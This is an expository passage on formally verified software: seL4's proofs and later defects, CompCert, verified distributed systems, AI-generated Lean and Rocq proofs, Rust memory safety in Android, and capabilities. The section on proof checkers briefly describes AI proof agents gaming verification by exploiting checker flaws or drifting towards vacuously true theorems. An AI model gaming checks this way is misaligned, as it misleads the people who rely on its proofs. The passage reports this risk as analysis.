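Klein converts the effort into about $700 per line of code for the whole project, and less than $350 for the kernel proof alone. He quotes $1,000 per line for a high-level security certification, which does not require a proof of the code. He concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification covers other work too and mostly concerns security properties. The team estimated in 2010 that it could build and prove a similar kernel in eight person-years, twice the estimate for an ordinary kernel with no assurance.

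The first refinement proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or the design. The second uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, 16 of which testing and other checks had caught. Most of the 160 were slips such as typing errors or misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Later changes can take far longer to prove than to write. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke central invariants about capabilities, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Heiser adds that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is a strong reason to keep a verified kernel small.

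### Defects since 2009

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the team finished the integrity proof. A valid proof rules out such defects, so this record is mainly evidence that the prover and the model of C were sound. An error in either could have let a defect through, but more than 15 years of use have not exposed one.

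Outside the proofs, seL4's record looks more like that of other careful software. The Foundation reports defects in mature but unverified configurations. Version 13.0.0, released in July 2024, fixed a null-pointer crash in the multicore version for Arm hypervisors, an error that the proof excludes from verified code (*seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release*, 2024). Version 14.0.0 fixed a crash in x86 virtualisation that had been present since version 4.0.0 (*seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, 2025). Even verified configurations had small defects in every area that the proofs assume rather than check, including startup code and the behaviour of the hardware and the compiler.

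The *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* notes (2026) describe a critical bug on 32-bit Arm that was present in every earlier version. A program could keep a capability to a page of memory that was no longer mapped to any address, and ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on it. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, so the processor faulted inside the kernel and the whole system crashed. The bug affected verified configurations with hypervisor mode off, including the one for the Sabre Lite, the board with the fullest set of proofs.

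The theorem that the kernel never crashes assumed that cache operations had no effect on the C program's memory. The team stated this assumption in 2010 and warned that it was "only true if they are used correctly". The kernel used these operations incorrectly for 17 years, so it could crash without contradicting the theorem. Only a program with the authority to map and unmap page tables could trigger the crash, and the two standard frameworks for building fixed seL4 systems do not give components that authority.

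The same release fixed a register leak between threads, which also affected verified Arm configurations because the proofs assume that the thread-switching code is correct. It also fixed a vulnerability in an unverified x86 configuration that let an attacker run arbitrary code in the kernel. Work on the new proofs for time budgets had uncovered some of the other faults it fixed. For version 17.0.0, later in 2026, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. The AI company Anthropic reported some of the issues fixed in that version.

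### The disputed memory bug

Critics of seL4 have pointed to a memory-corruption bug that the developers fixed some years ago by changing both the kernel and its proof. In *The SeL4 Microkernel*, a 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter said the kernel had overwritten a message it had just created. Another replied that the bug only damaged a user program's register, which would not endanger the kernel. A third said that verified builds had never had a bug in their C code, and the first commenter answered that this bug affected all architectures.

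Commenters on both sides said that the specification allowed the fault and the code followed it. If so, the bug probably lay in a verified configuration, since fixing a fault outside the proofs would not have required changing them. The discussion does not settle which configurations were affected. The bug would also be compatible with the Foundation's record, because a functional-correctness defect is a difference between code and specification, and here the two matched. That distinction is of little use to someone whose program received a damaged message. As on line 14, the specification itself needed checking.

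### Attacks on a helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested the kernel's isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4 and confined less trusted software, such as the camera's, to a Linux virtual machine. DARPA then gave a *red team*, a group of professional attackers, full control of that virtual machine and about six weeks, but they did not manage to break out and interfere with the rest of the system. During a 2017 flight, malicious camera software and an infected USB stick were used to attack the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course, and the safety pilot on board did not have to touch the controls.

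The result is more informative than that of an ordinary penetration test because the red team started with control of a component, which an attacker normally has to work to get. But the test covered only one system for a limited time, and seL4's developers had helped set that system up. DARPA repeated the challenge in public in 2021, when it invited visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON to steal a drone. Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

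seL4 provides no file system, network services or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". The carmaker NIO has used it in production cars since 2024, but most successful deployments have involved either its creators or companies that hired several graduates of their university, and few organisations have that kind of help. Newer systems built on seL4, such as LionsOS, hide much of the complexity of using it directly. The LionsOS developers expect to finish verifying their own code in 2027.

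## Where bugs remain in verified software

seL4's defect record comes mostly from the people who maintain the kernel. Outsiders have tried to break several other verified programs, and their attempts serve as experiments on what a proof buys. If the proofs hold, any bugs should turn up outside the proved code or in something that the proof took for granted.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

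CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011 the proof covered the optimisation passes but not all of the front end, which translates the C text into a simpler form. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert that year with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they compiled each one with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler had probably made a mistake.

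*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert. Yang and colleagues used about six CPU-years to test CompCert and found no wrong-code errors, where a compiler silently changes what a correct program does, in its verified middle end. The errors they found were in other parts, including the unverified front end. This is close to a controlled comparison because the other compilers were given the same tests and had errors in their optimising passes.

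### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which must agree on the order of requests even when some of them crash or the network loses messages. The protocols for this are hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the interface layer, the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

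Nine of the 11 interface bugs could crash or hang a server. One of the worst lost data. After every 1,000 events, Verdi saved a snapshot of its state so that it could discard its log of past events. The code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps left no snapshot.

One specification bug concerned repeated requests. A client that receives no answer resends its request, and the server should not carry it out twice. IronFleet's code removed duplicates, but its specification didn't require this, so the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled the removal by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to the source code to document it.

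Two bugs in IronFleet's verification tools together made its build program accept every program as verified, even one that asserted "false". The IronFleet package shipped a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The build program read only the verifier's first message, which gave the number of errors found, and not the second, which reported any prover crash.

One of the 11 interface bugs is hard to classify. A Verdi function that finds missing log entries calls itself once per entry. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function could run out of stack memory and crash the leading server. The tools had generated this function from proved code, but Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime environment because the proof did not cover memory use. As with the cache operations in seL4, the program could fail even though the theorem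 was true.

For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in everyday use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. The counts are not comparable with those for the verified systems, because the unverified systems are large products with many users, and most of their bugs were in storage and management tools that the research prototypes lack. The difference in where the bugs occurred is more informative. A proved component fails only if a mistake in the code is hidden by a matching mistake in the specification or the tools, whereas a single mistake is enough to cause a failure in the interface layer. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three verified systems and no interface bugs.

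### A verified compression program

Lean is a theorem prover that doubles as a programming language. In 2026 ten AI agents used it to write and prove lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems says that for any data d smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

This theorem covers only files that lean-zip has compressed itself. An attacker would send a different kind of file.

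The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on verified code. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent, a Claude model, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed software many altered inputs to make it fail. They completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours and found no memory fault in the verified code.

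They did find two faults outside it, and both can start in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. It takes the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requests that much memory without checking the figure against the real file. A 156-byte archive that claims to hold several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and crash. If the archive claims 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, something worse happens in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum wraps around:

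(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which a 64-bit processor stores as 23

The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and lets the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the flaw, and every program proved correct in Lean relied on the runtime being correct.

The clean result for the verified code is limited evidence for the value of proof. Lean's language rules already exclude most memory errors, so an unproved Lean program might have done about as well. Fuzzers of this kind look for crashes and memory errors, and would probably not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes. The round-trip theorem does rule out that error for files that lean-zip compressed itself.

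### When the checker accepts a false statement

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an excellent job for language models because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Since the checker is small and itself verified, he considers it "virtually impossible" to get a bad proof past it.

A flaw that the security firm Trail of Bits found in Lean in 2026 shows how that can fail without any error in the checker's core. A Lean proof can compute a value in two ways. The ordinary evaluator works through the logical definitions step by step. A faster method, `native_decide`, runs compiled code and accepts the answer on trust. The two disagreed about a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.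 The contradiction follows in three lines:

```
piece = ""                           (logical definition)
piece = "a truly marvelous proof"    (compiled code)
so  "" = "a truly marvelous proof"
```

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* derives the theorem from a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean 4.33.1 marks the proof as correct because of a flaw that affected all stable versions up to and including that one. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the bug report and removed the remaining disagreement five days later.

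Lean's standard `#print axioms` command, which lists the unproved assumptions on which a theorem rests, would have exposed the false proof. For this theorem it lists Lean's three usual axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`) and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. A reviewer who permits only the first three would have rejected the proof. A second, independent checker would not have been enough by itself, because a checker accepts axioms unless it is configured to reject them. Catching the underlying flaw would have required testing the compiled function against its logical definition at extreme positions.

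Fonseca and colleagues remarked in 2017 that errors in verification tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary. A person writing a proof by hand will rarely hit such an error by accident, but an AI system that keeps revising its proof until the checker accepts it is more likely to find one, whether or not its training encourages cheating.

Simpler checkers also have bugs. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude try to prove that the safe part of the programming language Rust never accesses invalid memory. Claude instead produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. That program exploits a bug that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. The same project found over 100 flaws in the checker that Linux uses to screen small programs before running them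 inside the kernel.

### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

lean-zip's agents wrote a new program in a language suited to proof. Most software already exists, in C or C++, and nobody is going to rewrite it all. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the verification company Theorem that left the libraries in their original languages and proved theorems about the compiled code.

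The project started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library there comes with small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned these fuzz-test entry points into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the results cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and each has this form:

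```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
the program exits normally, with
no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion
```

A fuzzer checks the same conditions, but only for the inputs it tries. There are 2⁸⁰ possible ten-byte inputs, about 10²⁴, and the lean-zip campaign made about 10⁸ runs. Fuzzers find many bugs by choosing inputs well, but they cannot show that none are left.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) in Rocq, the theorem prover formerly called Coq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical proof size of 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. That is too much text for a person to review, but nobody has to review it as long as the checker and the theorem's statement are right.

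Trying to prove that a library never crashes also reveals bugs that make it crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, so some of the theorems apply to repaired versions of the libraries. One error was in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026) lists it as a medium-severity bug in which a deeply nested document makes the parser write past the end of a memory block.

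Because a crash is a failure in any library, reusing the fuzz tests meant the team didn't have to specify what each library is for. But the theorem doesn't establish that a library's output is correct, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would also satisfy it. Two smaller parts of the project did prove that code follows a specification. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published zlib standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. Python has no official formal description, so the team also compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard implementation, on 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

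The theorems hold in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and do not cover multithreading, libraries linked when the program starts, or faulty hardware. The biggest restriction is the choice of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem's statement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and link them to a different C library, glibc. A proof about one binary does not carry over to another binary made from the same source. So far, the project's direct benefit to most users is therefore the bug fixes, which apply to the shared source code.

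Leip's own team, at the security firm Zellic, has started on the harder case of x86 programs linked to glibc. On the x86 processor they chose, glibc's routine for comparing two strings takes 316 instructions, while the RISC-V library's takes 14. About six weeks after starting, the team published what they believe is the first proof to cover a complete run of such a program. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the one in their test machine, that every memory request to Linux succeeds, and that nothing outside the program interferes. It doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins.

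### Whether the difficulty has moved to the specification

Even if machines can write the proofs, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the model of the program. They work for a verification company that sells help with this, but they support the claim with measurements. In one benchmark, language models wrote formal models of real distributed systems. Nearly all the formal models were syntactically valid, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When asked to model a system called Etcd, Claude essentially returned the textbook version of Etcd's protocol, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd itself. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

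A false claim can become provable when it is translated into a formal language. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave a translation model the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, and the model wrote it in Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean will accept a proof of it. An agent that gets credit for finished proofs has an incentive to drift towards such statements.

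People make the same kind of error. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the developers of a verified cryptographic library, reports that the library's formal specification of ML-KEM, a US encryption standard, had computed a different function from the standard since the first version in August 2024. The project's settings made the prover accept the relevant proof without checking it, so verification did not reveal the mismatch. A status file nevertheless listed that part as verified.

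The older evidence supports a broader version of Tolmach and Klaus's claim. Of the 16 bugs Fonseca and colleagues found, only two were in specifications, while 11 were in code that broke the proof's assumptions about networks, disks and memory. In lean-zip, no theorem covered the archive reader, and the proofs assumed that the Lean runtime was correct. So far, assumptions about a program's environment have caused more problems than wrong specifications. That could change, because the early specifications were written by experts who had staked their reputations on them, and colleagues read them closely. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than such readers can check. He proposes that people stop using the phrase and always name the properties they have proved.

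A proof that a program won't crash needs almost no specification particular to that program, but a proof of security goals needs a good deal more. Google DeepMind's AI agents proved properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app, including that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the prover agents could not change them. Someone still has to read and trust those 26,000 lines, about three times as many as in the C code of the original seL4. The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side channels such as timing (*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*).

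Developers of ordinary software often don't write down the rules it should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as a conflict with these implicit rules. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the two simplest worked best. Faisal identifies these as plain code review and informal proof, in which the model argues that the program is correct and treats each failed step as a possible bug. Both methods work without a finished specification, though they provide no guarantee.

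Engineers can test a specification where one exists. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly damages a program and reruns the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. On three IronFleet functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable duplicate removal while still passing verification. They also exposed the same gap by proving from the specification alone that a single request to a counter could leave it at any value.

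## Memory-safe languages: Android's move to Rust

A proof about one library does not protect other libraries. When a rule should hold for every program, a programming language can do better, because its compiler can enforce the rule on every program it accepts. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls such rules universal properties and contrasts them with rules specific to one program, such as that every voter can vote only once. *Memory safety* is a universal property. It guarantees that a program touches only memory the system has given it, within that memory's bounds and during its lifetime. Rust largely provides this guarantee, which C and C++ lack. Since Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust, it has published enough data to test how much the guarantee helps.

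### Two ways to misuse memory

In a *buffer overflow*, a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. Two lines of C are enough:

```c
char name[8];
strcpy(name, input);     /* copies until the input ends */
```

The block `name` has room for eight characters, but `strcpy` copies the whole input, however long it is. The extra characters overwrite the memory after the block. If that memory holds the address where the processor should continue after the current function, an attacker who chooses the input can also choose which code runs next.

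In a *use-after-free*, the program gives memory back but keeps its address and uses it again. This example is in C++:

```cpp
int *head = &v[0];       // address of the first number in list v
v.push_back(2);          // add a number to the list
*head = 23;              // write to the remembered address
```

When a list has filled its block of memory, `push_back` copies it to a larger block and frees the old one, but `head` still holds the old address. The last line then writes to memory that may already hold something else. A test can easily miss this, because the program works whenever the block has room for one more number.

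### Ownership and borrowing

The Rust compiler rejects the same program:

```rust
let head = &mut v[0];
v.push(2);               // compile-time error
*head = 23;
```

Every value in Rust has one *owner*, the variable responsible for it. If the program passes a list to another function or thread, ownership moves with it, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. The compiler also inserts code that frees a value's memory when its owner goes out of scope, unless the value has moved to another owner. Programmers therefore don't free memory by hand, and Rust needs no garbage collector to search for unused memory while the program runs.

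Code can also *borrow* a value through a reference. At any moment, a value may have either any number of shared references, which only allow reading, or a single mutable reference, which also allows writing. In the example, `head` borrows the whole list mutably until its last use. `push` needs a mutable reference to the same list, so the two borrows would overlap. If the programmer moves the last line above the `push`, the first borrow ends before the second begins, and the compiler accepts the program. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the rule also prevents data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes.

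The compiler also rejects some harmless programs. If the block has spare room, `push` leaves the list where it is and `head` stays valid, but the program still won't compile. The compiler is conservative in the same way as the simple checker that ignored the flag in the secret-file example.

### Array bounds

The compiler cannot settle every question about memory in advance. In the expression `v[i]`, the position i may come from a file or a network message, so it is unknown until the program runs. The compiler therefore adds a check:

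```
if i is less than the length of v
then use element i
else stop with an error (a "panic")
```

A type-safe language like Rust combines two of the three approaches. It excludes use-after-free by construction and stops overflows by runtime enforcement, with the panic as the fallback action. The panic protects the memory, but an attacker who can supply a bad index can still stop the program. This causes an outage on a server, though stopping is usually safe for a train.

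### Unsafe blocks and what RustBelt proved

A type system is *sound* if every program its checker accepts has the promised property when it runs. For Rust, that property is the absence of *undefined behaviour*, a class of errors that includes invalid memory accesses and data races.

Some useful code cannot follow the ownership rules. *RustGo* (2026) gives the example of a doubly linked list, in which each element points to both its neighbours, so that every element has two others pointing at it. Rust lets programmers write such code in `unsafe` blocks. According to *MISRust* (2026), these blocks permit five extra operations:

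- following a raw pointer, an address whose validity the compiler does not track
- calling a function that its author has declared unsafe
- using a global variable that can change
- implementing an unsafe trait, an interface with promises that the compiler cannot check
- accessing a field of a union, which stores different types of data in the same place

The borrow checker still checks ordinary references inside unsafe blocks. *MISRust* compared Rust with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. Of the 69 rules that still matter in Rust, programmers can break 36 only in unsafe code.

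Rust's standard library contains a lot of unsafe code behind functions that safe code can call. Its `Cell` type, for example, lets a program change a number through a shared reference, which seems to break the borrowing rule. This is safe because `Cell` only gives out copies of its contents, so no other code can hold a pointer into it, and because the compiler rejects programs that share a `Cell` between threads.

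Jung and colleagues turned arguments of this kind into a machine-checked proof. They defined a small language, λRust, with Rust's central features, and gave each type a logical meaning that states what code holding such a value may do with memory. The proof has three parts:

1. The typing rules are correct under this interpretation.
2. A program that satisfies the interpretation never has undefined behaviour.
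3. Each library with unsafe code inside it satisfies the interpretation of its own interface.

The first two parts had to be proved only once. The third has to be proved separately for every library, and the team did this for λRust versions of `Cell`, the lock type `Mutex` and several others. Together, the parts show that a well-typed program is safe if all its unsafe code is in libraries for which the third part has been proved. The proof for a library cannot assume that callers are careful, because the library has to be safe for every caller that the type checker accepts.

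λRust leaves out traits and the weaker orderings of memory access that real processors allow, and the theorem does not cover the actual compiler. Jung and colleagues found a previously unknown soundness bug in Rust while studying the model. AI tools have since found many more. The five-line program from Anthropic's search borrows an element of an array and then, while still computing the element's index, frees the memory that holds it. Faisal reports that about 178 similar soundness issues remain open. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, describes another bug, which the Rust project says only deliberately malicious code would exploit.

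The standard library has similar problems. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to find several memory errors there, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust can trigger. In one recurring pattern, unsafe code relies on a function supplied by the caller to be correct. For example, a library might call that function to get the number of items, reserve space for that many, and then write items without counting them. If the function returned too low a number, the library would write past the end of the reserved space, even if the caller's code was all safe Rust. The third part of the RustBelt proof would rule out this kind of error.

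These bugs matter mainly to people who want to run a stranger's Rust code inside their own program and rely on the compiler to contain it. Few programmers would write such contrived code by accident. seL4's proof covers malicious programs, but Rust's compiler does not yet offer the same protection.

### Android's figures

According to Google, 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 were memory-safety flaws. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News, so an increase in other flaws doesn't fully explain the falling share.

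Google achieved this without replacing most of its old code. It focused on new code and adopted Rust gradually there. Until 2022, Google's Android developers added far more C++ than Rust, and in 2025 they added only slightly more Rust than C++. The old code probably yields fewer flaws each year as people find and fix them, so the total falls once developers stop adding new ones.

Vander Stoep also reports that Rust has made development faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in review. Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Differences in skill probably don't explain much of this, because many of the same developers work in both languages. The age of the code might explain more, because C++ changes are more likely to touch old, tangled components. Even if Rust had no effect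 on speed, using it would still take far less effort than a proof like seL4's, which took 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

### The near-miss

In 2025 Google almost shipped its first memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code, in a decoder for AVIF images called CrabbyAVIF. Image decoders are attractive targets because attackers can send a phone a picture and choose every byte of it. Unsafe code in the decoder could write past the end of a block of memory. The Hacker News reports that the flaw could have let an attacker run code remotely and had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10.

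Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have stopped the attack. An allocator hands out blocks of memory, and Scudo surrounds its larger blocks with *guard pages*, areas that the program may not access. The flaw was a linear overflow, which writes one byte after another, so it would have hit a guard page before reaching other data, and the processor would have stopped the program. Vander Stoep says this made the flaw impossible to exploit, not just unlikely to be exploited successfully.

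The guard pages also helped Google find the bug by turning silent corruption into a crash. The crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response until Google corrected the reports. Google fixed the flaw before any public release and listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48530 so that the patch would get high priority. Scudo is Android's default allocator but is not yet mandatory, so a phone maker that chose a different one might not have had this protection. As with the coded processor on line 14, runtime enforcement protected against a fault that the construction method did not prevent. Processors can provide similar checks in hardware through bounds checks and memory tagging.

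### Could luck or a short search explain the record?

Android has about 5 million lines of Rust. Counting the near-miss as one vulnerability, Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. About 4% of the Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would have about 200 flaws, but Google reported only one.

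One event is not much to base a rate on. To see how far off the estimate could be, assume that flaws appear independently at a constant average rate. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, then

P(at most one flaw) = e^(−λ) (1 + λ)

P(at least one flaw) = 1 − e^(−λ)

The first probability falls to 2.5% when λ is about 5.57, and the second when λ is about 0.025. Dividing these two values of λ by 5 million lines gives a 95% interval of about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. At the historical rate for C and C++, the same amount of code would have about 5,000 flaws, so chance alone cannot explain the gap.

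Part of the gap may exist because researchers have had many years to attack Android's C and C++ code, while most of the Rust is only a few years old. If they have found nearly all the memory-safety flaws in the C and C++ code but only one in a hundred of those in the Rust, the estimate for Rust rises to 20 per million lines and the upper limit to about 110, which is still a ninth of the figure for C and C++. Even the upper limit would match that figure only if researchers had found just one in 900 of the Rust flaws.

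A fairer comparison would be between Rust and C++ that the same developers wrote in the same years, but Vander Stoep gives no separate rate for that C++. New C++ probably has a lower rate of memory errors than the historical average, because developers now have better tools for finding them.

The figures also come from a single company, which decides which reports count as vulnerabilities. Li-Yates (2026) says in *justafewbugs* that Google closed eight of the researcher's reports as duplicates or harmless and then fixed the reported code. This account gives one side of a dispute over rewards and is not about Rust in particular. Undercounting alone could explain a gap this large only if Google undercounted flaws in Rust far more than flaws in C++.

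A second flaw became public a month after Vander Stoep's report. It was in the Rust version of Binder, the part of the Linux kernel that passes messages between Android programs. An unsafe block removed entries from a list, and the programmer argued in a comment that no other list could contain them. But another function briefly moved the entries to a temporary list, so two threads could change the same pointers at once and corrupt memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. Adding this flaw to Android's count only moves the interval to about 0.05 to 1.4 per million lines.

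Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, announced the first CVE for Rust code in Linux and noted that the kernel's C code had received 159 on the same day (gregkh, 2025). He later guessed, in the forum thread *CVEs for experimental (rust) code ?* (2025), that Rust had so few because the kernel had used so little of it. The two languages also have different standards for what counts as a flaw, and Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, wants people to consider this before they compare totals. A Rust library is at fault if any safe caller could make it corrupt memory, even if no existing program does so, whereas in C people usually blame the caller.

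### Flaws that memory safety does not prevent

If less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws, more than 80% are of other kinds, and the total is still large. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update patched 216 flaws, 23 of them critical.

A set of Rust programs outside Android gives a better idea of what is left. In April 2026 Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, disclosed 44 CVEs in uutils, a Rust rewrite of basic Unix commands such as `cp` and `rm`. According to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, none of them was a memory-safety flaw. The largest group involved programs that use the same file path twice. The `install` command, for example, did this:

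```
delete the file at path p
create a file at path p and write to it
```

Between the two steps, an attacker with access to the folder can put a link at p to the system's password file. If an administrator is running the command, the command then overwrites that file. Both steps are memory-safe, and Rust's type system has no information about what other programs do to the file system between them.

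Other flaws came from the rewrite. In the original C version, `kill -1` selects signal number 1 and waits for the user to name a process. The Rust version sent a signal to every process the user could see. The Rust `sort` panicked when a list of files contained a name that was not valid UTF-8, so one such name could stop a scheduled job. Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the C versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of the path flaws.

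The C versions have also had flaws, including buffer overflows in several recent years. corrode concedes that the audit may have missed memory-safety flaws in uutils, and that the originals' developers have had 40 years to find and fix them. Rewriting old code can remove one class of flaw and still introduce mistakes that the original programs do not make.

Differential fuzzing reduces this risk by giving the old and new versions the same generated inputs and comparing their behaviour. Google used it when it replaced giflib, a C library for GIF images, with an AI-assisted translation into Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version was as fast as the old one but that the translation still needed human oversight.

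Types can also rule out some flaws unrelated to memory. Kroah-Hartman supports a proposed Rust type for data that enters the Linux kernel from user programs or hardware. The compiler would treat this data as untrusted until the kernel had checked it, much as an information-flow type system keeps secret data away from public outputs. In a 2026 talk, he predicted that the type could prevent about 80% of the kernel's CVEs (It's FOSS, *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!*, 2026). The proposal is still in development, and it could protect only code written in Rust.

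## Capability systems, from the confused deputy to CHERI

The `install` flaw in the Rust rewrite of Unix commands arises because the program names a file by its path, and the operating system checks only whether the user running it may write to whatever file the path leads to at that moment. Capabilities, which seL4 uses to control access, avoid this problem because the token that identifies a file also carries the right to use it.

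### Checking the caller or checking a token

Access permissions can be represented as a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in each cell. An *access control list* is one column of this table, stored with the resource. On each request, the system identifies the caller and looks it up in the list. A capability system stores the rows instead. Each program holds tokens for the resources it may use, and when it presents one, the system checks only that the token is genuine and permits the operation.

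*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities differ in how programs make requests and how rights change over time. Many people had concluded that the two designs are equivalent because the table's rows and columns contain the same cells, but the table is a snapshot and leaves out both differences. Under access lists, a program names a file and the system applies whatever rights the caller has, without the program choosing among them. The paper calls this *ambient authority*. In practice, such systems also treat everything a user runs as that user, whereas a program with capabilities can start another program and give it only a few of its tokens. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later proved that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

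### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The classic example of the difference comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes a compiler there that kept usage statistics in a file called STAT. To let it write this file, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write anywhere in its home directory, which also contained BILL, the file that held customers' billing information. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered BILL. The system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

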